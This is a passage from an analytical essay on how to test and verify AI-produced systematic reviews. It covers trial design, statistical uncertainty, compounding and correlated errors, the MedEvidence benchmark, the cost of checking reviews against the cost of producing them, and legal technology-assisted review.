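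Researchers at Merck and IMO Health compared their own platform with expert researchers on a single review of pneumococcal vaccination. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* reports that the platform's accuracy was 0.87 on full texts and 0.86 on data extraction. An older study, *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, tested RobotReviewer, a tool for rating risk of bias, in two live reviews. The researchers wanted a human-only group, but neither project leader was interested, so they compared two semi-automated procedures instead. Trials that need a human-only group may therefore have to pay for one.

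The same approach works outside reviewing. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five evaluators tried to reproduce results from 20 machine learning and social science papers, with and without an AI agent. For the machine learning papers, nobody knew beforehand whether the results would reproduce. But the evaluators were also authors of the study, which could have influenced how they worked.

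### A parallel trial of whole reviews

A fuller trial would compare complete reviews. The organizers would register questions that no published review had answered and fix the eligibility criteria, main outcome and search date for each. An AI-led team and a human-only team would then review the same question, from the search to the conclusion. The AI-led team would have one system, with its model version locked, and overseers with a fixed number of hours. Neither team would see the other's work or publish anything until both had submitted their reviews, because the system could otherwise find the human team's preprint.

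For some questions, a second human team would also do the review, to show how much human reviews differ from each other. Suppose the AI-led and human estimates differ by an average of 0.40 headache days a month. If the two human teams' estimates differ by 0.35, the AI-led reviews are almost as close to the human reviews as the human reviews are to each other.

An independent panel would receive the finished reviews in the same format, without knowing who had produced them. It would settle the differences between them, audit a sample of the points the teams agreed on, and decide whether each main conclusion was acceptable. The panel could still miss a trial that every team had overlooked, or repeat an error in a published trial report. A large new trial that reported later would be a partial check on the panel too.

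This would become an experiment on oversight if overseers estimated, before the panel ruled, how likely it was to accept the AI-led conclusion. Good overseers would give high probabilities to the conclusions the panel accepted and low ones to those it rejected. Groups of overseers could use different methods, and some could have no training in reviewing.

### How many reviews a trial needs

In a test of whole reviews, the unit of analysis is the review. Fifteen reviews of 2,000 records each involve 30,000 screening decisions, but one misread criterion can cause hundreds of errors in the same review, and those errors are evidence of only one misunderstanding.

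Suppose the panel accepts 12 of 15 AI-led conclusions, or 80%. The exact 95% interval runs from 52% to 96%. If the true rate were 52%, 12 or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 96%, 12 or fewer would be about as rare. So the system might fail on almost half of all questions or on one in 25. More reviews narrow the range, but slowly:

| Acceptable conclusions | 95% interval |
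|---|---|
| 12 of 15 | 52% to 96% |
| 24 of 30 | 61% to 92% |
| 48 of 60 | 68% to 89% |
| 240 of 300 | 75% to 84% |

Comparing the AI-led reviews with human ones is no easier. If the panel picks the better review for each of 15 questions, it must prefer the AI-led one at least 12 times for a two-sided test to reach the usual 5% threshold. Even if the AI-led review is better 70% of the time, the trial has only about a 30% chance of reaching that threshold.

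If each update uses only one tool, CESAR has even less data for each tool. A tool that succeeded in all seven of its reviews would have a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 100% for its success rate. Gartlehner's slides call the planned analysis exploratory and descriptive, which suits a study of this size.

Counting individual data elements makes results look more certain than they are. In the 2025 extraction trial, the 95% interval for the AI-assisted method's accuracy was 90.4% to 91.6%, which is what 9,341 independent elements would give. But elements from the same paper share its confusing tables and unclear definitions. Statisticians correct for this with

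design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of elements per study and ρ is how strongly errors within a study correlate. Here *m* is about 148. If ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is about 8.4, and the interval widens by the square root of that, from ±0.6 points to ±1.7. The two-point advantage for the AI-assisted method might then be due to chance. Differences between the six reviews could add further uncertainty.

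The Canadian protocol lists 4,400 elements as independent and gives an expected interval about seven points wide. But that many independent elements would give an interval about two points wide, and a seven-point interval corresponds to roughly 450. The wider interval may be more realistic, since 44 elements from the same paper are unlikely to be fully independent.

A trial of 60 questions would be expensive but possible. At the rate in SciConBench's main sample, Cochrane publishes 60 new or updated reviews in less than three months, though finding 60 entirely new ones would take longer. Gartlehner encourages other teams to adapt CESAR's protocol, and four teams could share the work by covering 15 reviews each and combining their results, if they all tested the same version of the same system.

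## Whether checking every stage makes the conclusion correct

Trials of whole reviews are slow and expensive, so an overseer will usually check an AI system's review stage by stage and trust the conclusion if every stage passes. This reasoning has three premises:

1. Someone checks every stage.
2. Each check is reliable, so a stage that passes is correct or very nearly correct.
3. The stages together determine the conclusion, so if they are all correct, the conclusion is too.

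If all three were exactly true, the conclusion would have to be sound. Ought held that people can expect a correct literature review only if the process is good. On that view a good process is necessary, but an overseer who checks only the stages also needs it to be sufficient.

### Approving a stage without checking it

Many review systems stop and wait for a person's approval, but people can approve a stage without checking it. *Usable Is Not Enough* describes CoSLR, a system that uses GPT-4o and requires the user to approve the search strategy, select the papers and approve the final report. Its 63 users, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, each tried it for only about 15 minutes. Afterwards, 35% reported high trust in its output "without additional human checking", 35% were neutral and 30% reported low trust.

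These ratings measure stated trust, not checking behaviour. Nobody recorded whether participants read anything before clicking "approve", and some may have thought "additional" meant beyond the mandatory checkpoints. The researchers didn't measure the accuracy of CoSLR's output either, so the trust may have been deserved. About 70% of participants also wanted more chances to intervene by hand, which doesn't suggest they were eager to skip checks.

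Users can pass any of CoSLR's checkpoints with a single click. The paper suggests requiring more effort where an undetected error would do the most damage, for example by making users open a cited source before they include a study. Users may resist this. The paper cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI when the software forced them to think, but also liked that software less. An experiment on oversight could at least log the documents each overseer opens, to show which stages nobody checked.

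### Losses from stage to stage

Suppose people do check every stage. They find that the search captured 95% of the eligible studies, that abstract screening kept 97% of those, and that full-text screening kept 98% of the rest. Each figure looks good, but the share of eligible studies that reaches the analysis is

0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90.

Out of 100 eligible studies, the search misses five, abstract screening loses about three more and full-text screening about two, leaving about 90. Elicit's own figures for the same stages (95%, 97% and 99.5%) give an overall sensitivity of about 92%. To keep 95% overall, three equally good stages would each need a sensitivity of about 98.3%.

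Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one describes the studies that reached that stage. If a developer tested each stage on all the eligible studies instead, the total loss may be smaller than multiplying suggests. A search might miss the same vaguely written trials that screening would have rejected, and a review can lose each trial only once. If the stages' losses overlapped completely, the review would keep 95% of the studies.

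The effect on the conclusion depends on which studies are lost. If each of the three trials pooled in the migraine review has an independent 90% chance of reaching the analysis, all three reach it only 73% of the time, and Trial B, the trial that matters most, is missing from one review in ten. The losses may also make the drug look better than it is, because a trial that found no effect on headaches may not mention them in its abstract, which would make it easier to reject by mistake.

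Errors that the checker misses accumulate in a similar way. Suppose each of five stages has a 20% chance of an error large enough to change the conclusion, and a checker catches and corrects 80% of such errors. Each stage then has a 4% chance of an uncorrected error, and the chance that the review contains at least one is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%.

### The same mistake in every trial

Those calculations treat errors as independent. Human errors often roughly are, which helps explain why they seldom changed the results in Hamilton's sample. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* cites a check of 42 reviews from one Cochrane group. Half contained errors, and all the data-handling errors changed a summary result, but none changed a review's conclusions. But an AI system that misunderstands something is likely to misunderstand it in every trial.

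Take *n* equally weighted studies whose errors each have variance *s*², where any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their sum is *n* terms of *s*² plus *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

(*s*²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The factor 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* is the design effect again, applied here to whole studies. With ten studies and a correlation of 0.3, it is 3.7, so averaging the ten studies reduces the error only as much as averaging 2.7 independent studies would. The table gives the typical size (standard deviation) of the error in the average when the typical error in one study is one headache day.

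| Studies | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.55 |

Adding studies soon stops helping, because the variance can't fall below *rs*². The formula also understates the error of a system whose errors all point the same way, because it assumes that errors average zero. If the system overstates the benefit in every trial by half a day, the pooled estimate overstates it by half a day, however many trials there are.

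One mistake of this kind is to read standard errors as standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how much patients differ from each other, and dividing it by the square root of the number of patients gives the standard error of their average. A trial report may print either one after a "±". When trials measure an outcome on different scales, reviewers divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation to get a standardized effect. With 16 patients in each group, the standard error is a quarter of the standard deviation, so dividing by it instead makes the effect look four times as large.

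Suppose ten equally weighted trials each have a true standardized effect of 0.4. The average rises to 0.52 if the system makes the mistake in one trial, and to 1.6 if it makes the mistake in all ten.

When all the trials use the same unit, as in the migraine review, the mistake mainly makes the result look too precise. If Trials A, B and C had 100, 400 and 25 patients per group, the mistake would change the estimate from −1.29 to −1.07 and narrow the 95% confidence interval from (−1.71, −0.86) to (−1.09, −1.04).

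People also mistake standard errors for standard deviations, which *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* calls one of the most common data-entry errors. Sandercock (2024), in *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, rechecked a highly cited meta-analysis on whether recreational football improves aerobic fitness. Nine of its 16 effect sizes apparently used standard errors, although the trial reports had clearly labelled them. Correcting them reduced the pooled effect from 1.46 standard deviations to 0.54. The apparent advantage of football over running fell from 0.68 to 0.29, and to a non-significant 0.20 once Sandercock also removed two suspected duplicates.

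Only three of the nine wrong values were large enough to look suspicious. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* describes a more obvious error, in which reviewers calculated an effect of 14.1 for a trial of squat strength when the correct figure was 3.1. Most readers would question an effect of 14.1, but they could take an effect of 1.6 to mean that the treatment worked.

A repeated mistake is in one respect easier to catch than an isolated one. If it affects all ten trials, a checker who carefully rereads any one of them will find it, whereas checking one trial at random will miss a mistake in a single trial nine times out of ten. But the checker has to consider what the numbers mean. If the reports print results like "12.4 ± 0.7" and the system wrongly records the second number as the standard deviation, a checker who only confirms that the number appears in the report will approve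 all ten trials.

A second AI model may also approve them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of wrong values and the other accepts 5%, the share of wrong values that both accept is 0.5% when their errors are independent. That share rises to about 2.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and it can be at most 5%.

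Using models from different developers seems to do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using two methods to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, so they may make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

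Shared errors of judgement are harder to catch than misread numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 appraised papers much as experts did, while Gemini models were more lenient. Reviewers normally differ a little in their ratings, so a checker would probably let one slightly lenient rating pass. But the same leniency on all twenty trials could raise the review's overall certainty rating.

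### Correct stages and a misleading conclusion

A conclusion can mislead even if no stage contains an error. Suppose Trials A and B also measured headache days at twelve months and days of missed work at six months. The table shows four analyses of the invented data.

| Analysis | Difference per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Headache days at six months, fixed effect | −1.29 | −1.71 to −0.86 |
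| Headache days at six months, random effects | −1.72 | −2.75 to −0.68 |
| Headache days at twelve months, fixed effect | −0.28 | −0.72 to 0.16 |
| Days of missed work at six months, fixed effect | −0.08 | −0.26 to 0.10 |

All four calculations are correct, but a review that reports only the random-effects result makes the drug look impressive. If the review included all four, patients would learn that the benefit may not last and may not help them get to work.

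A protocol is meant to stop reviewers from choosing the analysis after they see the results. It works less well when an AI system writes it, because the model's training data may have included the trial results, such as better outcomes at six months than at twelve, and these could influence its choice of analysis. The protocol would still be dated before the analysis, so a check of the dates would pass.

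Checking the choice of outcome as another stage would help, but reviewers make many such choices, and each can be defensible. If five choices could each reasonably go either way, all five would favour the drug by chance in only one in 32 reviews. A checker who approves them one at a time may never notice that they all favour the drug.

The text can also overstate the evidence. If the certainty is low, the abstract should say that the drug "may" prevent headaches, and a checker can compare the wording with the certainty rating. A checker will find it harder to notice that a carefully worded abstract omits the twelve-month result.

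### MedEvidence

In SciConBench, most of the agent logs that researchers examined contained mistakes in combining the evidence, but those agents also had to find the studies. The MedEvidence benchmark isolates the last step by giving the model the right studies, so it only has to draw the conclusion. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, wrote 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. The model can answer that an outcome is higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another, that the effect is uncertain, or that there isn't enough data. To make the question answerable, the studies with usable numbers had to carry at least 75% of the weight in the original analysis.

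None of the 24 models did well. DeepSeek V3 was the most accurate at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Reasoning models weren't consistently better, and medical fine-tuning didn't help. The conference version of the paper, by Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), added a 25th model and reported the same top scores.

The published examples show several ways to go wrong with the right studies:

| Question | What the studies found | Cochrane's answer | Model's answer |
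|---|---|---|---|
| Do more patients survive if untrained bystanders give CPR without pausing for rescue breaths? | No significant difference in any of three trials, but a significant one when pooled | Higher | No difference |
| Does daily testing of school contacts, instead of isolation, change the rate of COVID-19 infection? | One trial with a wide confidence interval and many missing tests | Uncertain effect | No difference |
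| Does methylphenidate reduce fatigue in Parkinson's disease? | One trial in which the drug group improved significantly from its own baseline and the placebo group didn't | No difference | Lower |

The CPR example shows most clearly why checking each stage is not enough. The model correctly reported that no trial had found a significant difference, but then in effect counted the trials as votes instead of pooling their results. Three trials that each fall short of significance can reach it together, because pooling them reduces the uncertainty. A checker who compared the model's summary of each trial with the trial report would have found no errors.

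Models did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", which they often confused with "no difference". The distinction matters to patients because "uncertain effect" means researchers don't know whether a treatment works, while "no difference" means it probably makes little difference.

Accuracy also depended on whether the individual studies pointed to the review's answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all of them did, and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as evidence that models struggle to weigh evidence critically. But part of the gap may arise because the researchers also used DeepSeek V3 to judge what each study showed, and when it misread a study, it would probably also get the final question wrong. No model reached 60% accuracy even on questions with only one relevant study, so the difficulty isn't only in combining studies.

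Several features of the test make the models look worse than a full review system would. Full text was available for only 114 of the 329 articles, so the models often saw just an abstract. They also had to answer directly, while most systems that produce a pooled estimate use statistical software for the calculation. That software would have given the right answer to the CPR question. The scoring was also strict, and DeepSeek V3 apparently lost credit for one correct answer because the answer was in bold.

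Human experts were not clearly better than DeepSeek V3. Three clinicians each answered 20 questions from the same material, taking about ten minutes per question, and averaged 72%. The best scored 75%, but with 20 questions the 95% interval runs from 51% to 91%, which includes DeepSeek V3's score.

All these models are well behind those of late 2026. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that GPT-5 beat the much weaker GPT-4o-mini by only 2% to 6% on questions from systematic reviews. But GPT-4o-mini did far better on highly cited reviews than on obscure ones, so that test may partly measure what models remember. MedEvidence is still good evidence that the last step needs its own check, but it is a poor estimate of how often current systems fail at that step.

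### Checks on the whole review

An overseer can begin by finding the few studies that most affect the result. In the migraine review, that means Trial B, which the overseer should reread in full, checking its eligibility, its dropouts and what each number means.

The weights also show how large a missed trial would have to be to change the conclusion. If a missed trial found no effect and had weight *w*, the fixed-effect estimate would become −27/(21 + *w*). To make the result non-significant, *w* would have to be about 169, or eight times the combined weight of the three trials. But any weight above 6 would reduce the estimated benefit to less than one headache day a month, and Trial B alone has a weight of 16. An overseer can therefore be fairly relaxed about missed trials if the review concludes that the drug prevents some headaches, but not if it concludes that the drug prevents at least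 one headache day a month.

Sensitivity analyses repeat the calculation with other defensible choices, such as a different time point or model. The overseer should list these analyses before seeing any results, because a system that picks its own could pick only those unlikely to change the conclusion. The list should also cover misreadings that might affect every trial. Leaving out one study at a time wouldn't have corrected the football meta-analysis, because at least eight of the nine wrong values would always have remained.

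Comparing the extracted numbers with the rest of the trial report can expose that kind of error. Trial C's difference of −3.0 with a standard error of 1.0 gives a p-value of about 0.003, which the report would probably state. If the system mistakes standard errors for standard deviations, it will calculate that the difference is 15 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value far smaller than the reported one.

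A third option is to have someone else redo the review. Rerunning the same model mostly shows how much its answers vary at random, and using other models adds less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for correlated errors, the nine were worth

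9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The correlation may be different for systematic reviews, but a unanimous panel of models is clearly weaker evidence than it looks.

An overseer learns more from a rerun that changes more than just the model. A person could extract the data from Trial B without seeing the system's values, or take the results from a trial registry instead of the published paper. An expert could also look at the forest plot and certainty ratings and write a conclusion before reading the system's.

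If only models are available, the overseer can ask each one about a claim and its opposite, for example that patients on the drug had fewer headache days than patients on placebo, and that they had more. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and the overseer doesn't need to know which. When Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. It can't expose a consistent misreading, such as treating every standard error as a standard deviation, so someone still has to check the trial reports.

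## The cost of verifying a review compared with producing one

Verification cost is the human time and money needed to reach a stated level of confidence in a finished piece of work. It depends largely on the level chosen. In the migraine review, an overseer can become fairly sure that the drug prevents some headaches by rereading the report of Trial B, but may have to repeat the search to be 95% sure that no eligible trial is missing.

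The cost of verifying a review is separate from the cost of running the system and from the errors that remain after the check. Li and colleagues had two clinicians check a small AI model's risk-of-bias ratings on 161 items, about 26% of which were wrong. One clinician corrected 13 of 42 wrong ratings and the other corrected 18 of 43. Neither changed a correct rating to a wrong one, but 16% to 18% of the ratings were still wrong afterwards. If each further checker caught the same share of the remaining errors, it would take four checkers to bring the error rate below 5%, and probably more, because each check leaves the errors that are hardest to spot.

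Oversight saves work only if running the system, checking its output and correcting the mistakes together take less effort than doing the review by hand to the same level of confidence. They may not if the checker has to read everything the system read, or lacks the knowledge to judge the output quickly. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) points out that an expert may need only minutes to assess a claim that takes a novice days, and that a short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate.

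*VEX-Bench* (2026) instead compares the cost of checking text with the cost of generating it. AI agents fact-checked misinformation written by other models. The cheapest articles cost about 0.1 cents to write and more than 20 cents to check, a ratio of over 100. The ratio is high mainly because writing has become so cheap, since 20 cents pays for only 14 seconds of a person's time at $50 an hour.

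*NOVA* (2026) argues that when checking takes far more work than generating, the rate of discovery depends mostly on how much people can check. If each review needs 20 hours of checking and a team has 40 hours a week, it can approve two reviews a week, however many the system writes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that organizations under pressure to automate will often use the unchecked reviews anyway.

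Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, doubts that better AI alone will solve this, partly because careless authors can always use worse systems. That is a serious problem for journals, but less so for an overseer who chooses the system. Ma also notes that each new reader of a paper has to work out which evidence supports which claim, and proposes that authors record these links once, in a form that others can check piece by piece. Systematic reviewers already record some of these links.

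### What LUMEN costs to run

In *LUMEN*, Huang and Lin (2026) reported the cost of each stage of an automated review. Their system of 11 AI agents writes the search strategy, searches four databases, screens abstracts and full texts, extracts data, rates risk of bias and certainty, pools the results with statistical software and drafts a manuscript. Two cheaper models score every abstract from 1 to 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolves their disagreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads each included paper three times to extract the data, and GPT-5.4 breaks ties.

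They ran LUMEN on five questions that already had published meta-analyses. Each run took between 5 and 11 hours.

| Review | Records screened | Abstract screening | Full-text screening | Data extraction | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants in older people | 3,756 | $20.37 | $0.66 | $3.72 | $1.35 | $26.10 |
| Therapy for insomnia with depression | 3,172 | $16.80 | $1.19 | $3.69 | $0.83 | $22.51 |
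| Gallbladder surgery | 4,334 | $5.69 | $2.41 | $9.50 | $1.91 | $19.51 |
| Pneumococcal vaccines | 1,389 | $7.30 | $2.70 | $10.67 | $1.98 | $22.65 |
| SGLT2 inhibitors for heart failure | 4,839 | $25.00 | $0.04 | $2.92 | $1.70 | $29.04 |

(The parts of the last row add up to $29.66. The published total seems to leave out one item of $0.62.)

The median cost of the five reviews was $22.65, and most of the money went on abstract screening and data extraction. Only four of the reviews support Huang and Lin's statement that screening costs rise in line with the number of records. Those four cost about half a cent per record, while the surgery review cost 0.13 cents. At the other reviews' rate, it would have cost about $37 in total, making it the most expensive of the five instead of the cheapest.

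Extracting the data three times cost 2.6 to 3.9 times as much as extracting it once, but produced 34 analyses with enough data to pool, compared with 22 and 6 for two single-pass alternatives. One of those alternatives also reversed the direction of an effect on surgical complications. Spending a few more dollars on computing can therefore remove errors that a person would otherwise have to find.

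Huang and Lin could compare 13 of LUMEN's results with published ones, and all 13 pointed in the same direction. For the heart failure drugs, four hazard ratios were within 1% of the published values. But matching the direction is an easy test, which AutoSynthesis would have passed with an estimate seven times the published one. With only 13 results, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 75%. The models may also have seen the published meta-analyses in training, since these date from 2022 to 2024. In the surgery review, LUMEN couldn't obtain 9 of the 15 studies in the published analysis.

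The $22.65 covers only the models, not the time people spend defining the question, checking the output and interpreting the results. LUMEN flagged between 49 and 309 records per review for a person to check. At 30 seconds each and $50 an hour, checking 309 records costs about $129, more than four times what the models cost for that review.

### What the 67 weeks measure

Huang and Lin contrast LUMEN with a traditional review, which they say takes a median of 67 weeks. The figure comes from Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017). *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* examined 195 medical reviews listed in a public registry. The 67 weeks is the mean, and the median was 65.8 weeks.

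More importantly, it measures calendar time from the registered start date to publication, which includes peer review and any weeks the team spent on other work. For systematic reviews of animal studies, *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* found a median of 11.5 months to submission and 16.2 months to publication, so publishing may account for more than a quarter of the total.

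Labour is a better comparison. Borah and colleagues cite an older analysis of time logs from 37 reviews by specialists at a private company. The median review took 1,110 hours, or about 28 weeks of full-time work for one person, and the range was 216 to 2,518 hours. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson, 2025) cites a cost of around $140,000 per review.

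Comparing $140,000 with $22.65 would still be misleading, because only the $140,000 pays for a review that people have checked. Huang and Lin prefer to compare months of screening and extraction with hours of validation and interpretation, but they didn't measure those hours.

### Rechecking 146,276 records

otto-SR reproduced 12 Cochrane reviews with 146,276 records in total. One person rechecking every record at 30 seconds each would need about 1,220 hours, or roughly 100 hours per review. This would save no time over having one person screen the records instead of the AI.

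The 30 seconds is an assumption, and measured speeds vary widely. Human reviewers took 66 seconds per abstract in *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, which would bring the total to about 2,690 hours. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that manual screening of 4,377 abstracts for a guideline on Crohn's disease took almost 13 hours, or about 11 seconds each. At that speed, the total would be about 430 hours.

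The table compares a full recheck with three policies that take less time. The calculations use four minutes for each full text, the human estimate in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews*, and 30 seconds for each abstract. The figures for disputed items assume that two models would flag 4.3% of records, the same share as in LUMEN's five reviews.

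| What the person checks | Items | Hours | Errors the check can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every record | 146,276 | 1,220 | Trials the search never retrieved |
| Only the included studies | 114 | 8 | Eligible trials the system rejected |
| Only disputed records | About 6,360 | 53 | Mistakes both models made |
| A random sample of rejected records | 3,000 | 25 | Any missed trial outside the sample |

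The three faster policies together take about 86 hours, or 7% of the time a full recheck takes. They would still miss an eligible trial that both models rejected and that wasn't in the sample.

Checking only the abstracts that models include can work very well, but a reviewer can't tell from those abstracts whether the models missed any relevant trials. In the Crohn's disease example, two models flagged 418 of the 4,377 abstracts, including all 25 relevant trials. A person could have checked those 418 in about 75 minutes. The guideline team knew that the models had missed nothing only because people had already screened all 4,377.

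Comparing models' answers can miss errors in a similar way. Huang and Lin also tested four screening setups on two datasets labelled by experts. In each dataset, all four setups missed the same eligible study, so comparing their answers would not have flagged it. Huang and Lin think the missed studies were borderline, which is plausible, but a borderline trial can still change a pooled estimate.

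### Claims that are quick or slow to check

If a system gives a page and quotation for each extracted number, a person might confirm that the number is there in about a minute. At that rate, a thousand numbers would take about 17 hours. Checking that the system has interpreted each number correctly takes longer.

A claim that no eligible study is missing is much harder to confirm. One overlooked trial disproves it, but a checker who finds none may not have looked in the right place. The checker would at least need to write a new search strategy without seeing the old one. *Evaluation of a new method for librarian‐mediated literature searches for systematic reviews* reports a median time for this task of 12.8 hours in earlier studies and 60 minutes with its own method. At 12.8 hours each, writing search strategies for twelve reviews would take 154 hours, nearly twice as long as the three quicker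 policies combined. Someone would then have to screen any new records the searches found.

A librarian's full share of the work is even larger. *It takes longer than you think*, a survey of medical librarians by Bullers, Howard and colleagues, found an average of 26.9 hours per review, including interviews with the team and documentation.

Risk-of-bias ratings are only partly easier to check than to produce. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* cites an average of 16.2 minutes for an experienced reviewer to rate one trial, and nearly six hours in complex cases. A checker can confirm a supporting quotation in seconds, but has to read much of the trial report to find out whether the system ignored a passage that contradicts the rating, and that reading is most of the work of rating the trial.

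In the SciConBench study, Jung and colleagues report that the doctors who labelled individual facts took an average of six minutes per fact. At that speed, checking a one-paragraph conclusion with 30 facts would take three hours. The doctors also had the finished Cochrane review in front of them. On a new question, they would have had to go back to the trials, which would presumably take much longer.

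### Whether the savings survive checking

Many published estimates of time saved leave out the time spent checking the AI's work. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, for example, compares about 10 hours of AI processing with 116 hours of duplicate human work, but advises people to verify the AI's answers. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* estimates 385 hours for human work and reports a 19-fold gain for its system, but warns that this isn't evidence that the system can replace experts.

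Sercombe and colleagues timed data extraction from 20 studies by hand and with a customized version of ChatGPT. The model took 27 seconds per study and a person took 36 minutes, but a person then needed 13 minutes to review the model's output. Checking therefore reduced the speedup from 81-fold to 2.7-fold. If checking took the same share of manual time in the 385-hour example, the 19-fold speedup there would fall to about 2.4-fold.

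A randomized crossover trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, estimated a smaller saving from AI assistance of 7.9 minutes per task, but the 95% interval ran from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 minutes saved. The table lists these results alongside those of three studies from earlier sections.

| Task | By hand | With AI, including checking | Errors left with AI |
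|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Sercombe and colleagues | 36 minutes | 13.4 minutes | Not measured |
| Extraction, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* | 34.5 minutes | 27.5 minutes | None in 9 answers |
| Extraction, Gartlehner and colleagues | Not given | Median of 41 minutes less | 9.0%, against 11.0% by hand |
| One forest plot, experts using AutoForest | 70.4 minutes | 29.8 minutes | 9.8% of extracted values |
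| A rapid review, Behavioural Insights Team | 117.75 hours | 90.5 hours | Not measured |

AI still seems to save time once its work is checked, but the saving is closer to half than to 95%. There is little evidence on tasks other than screening. *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?* found 56 studies of time savings, but 45 covered abstract screening and only two covered extraction. Gartlehner and colleagues also had trouble tracking time consistently.

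Later revisions can use up some of the time that AI tools save. In the exercise by the Behavioural Insights Team, the researcher with AI tools was 36 hours ahead by the end of the first draft, mostly because analysing and summarizing the papers went faster. Extra revisions then took up a quarter of that lead.

AI can also make checking faster. In *FactReview* (2026), people reviewed 36 research papers with and without AI-generated reports on each paper's claims. Without the reports, they found an average of 5.6 known problems per paper in 96 minutes. With them, they found 9.4 in 25 minutes, including the time to read the report and check its evidence. The reports still need checking, because when the AI raised points that human reviewers hadn't, participants rejected about 15% of its judgements after checking them.

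### Checking with a second model

A second model can reread every number in a review for a few dollars, but someone has to find out how reliable it is. The protocol for the Canadian extraction study, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, notes that nobody yet knows whether a model can reliably find and correct its own extraction errors. To test this, the researchers will give Claude a mix of its own correct and incorrect answers and see which ones it changes. People will first have to work out which answers are wrong.

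Validating the model judge in SciConBench also took hidden human work. At six minutes per fact, labelling the 248 facts used for validation would have taken two doctors about 50 hours between them. The judge could then label the roughly 8,000 facts that one agent wrote in the main test, which would have taken one doctor about 800 hours. Validating a judge would be a waste for a single conclusion, since a doctor could check all 30 facts in three hours.

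Validation on one topic may also not carry over to the next. On one of Huang and Lin's two screening datasets, GPT-4.1 Mini tied for the best sensitivity, finding 9 of 10 eligible studies. On the other, it found 32 of 38, while the other setups found 36.

Even when a well-tested second model rereads the extracted numbers, a person still has to check some of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 numbers are wrong, and the model flags 80, including 40 of the wrong ones. At a minute each, a person can check the 80 flagged numbers and a random 100 of the rest in three hours, while checking all 1,000 would take about 17 hours. The shorter check would leave about nine wrong numbers, and a single wrong standard error among them could double the pooled estimate.

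## How lawyers validate machine review of documents

Lawyers have argued for more than a decade about how to check a machine's review of documents. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents on a topic, a process called discovery. A company may have to search millions of emails and hand over those it considers relevant, except the legally privileged ones. The opponent never sees the rest, where the worst mistakes are, but still has to decide whether to trust the search.

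In technology-assisted review (TAR), people label some of the documents, and software uses the labels to rank or classify the others. In a common version, the software keeps sending people the unread documents it ranks highest and learns from each new label. People stop when few relevant documents turn up and leave the rest unread.

### How courts came to accept machine review

In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) tested many lawyers' assumption that the safest method was for a person to read every document. They cite a 1985 study that had already given reason to doubt people's sense of how much they had found. Paralegals in that study believed their keyword searches had found 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%.

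The data came from the Legal Track of TREC, an annual event at which the US standards agency NIST compares search methods. In 2009, teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, a collapsed energy company, for documents on subjects such as the destruction of evidence and fantasy football. Law students and professional reviewers labelled a sample of the documents for each subject. Teams could appeal against any label, and a senior lawyer decided the appeals. Grossman and Cormack used the corrected labels to score two teams' technology-assisted results and the human reviewers' original decisions.

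| Average over five requests | Technology-assisted | People reading everything (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |
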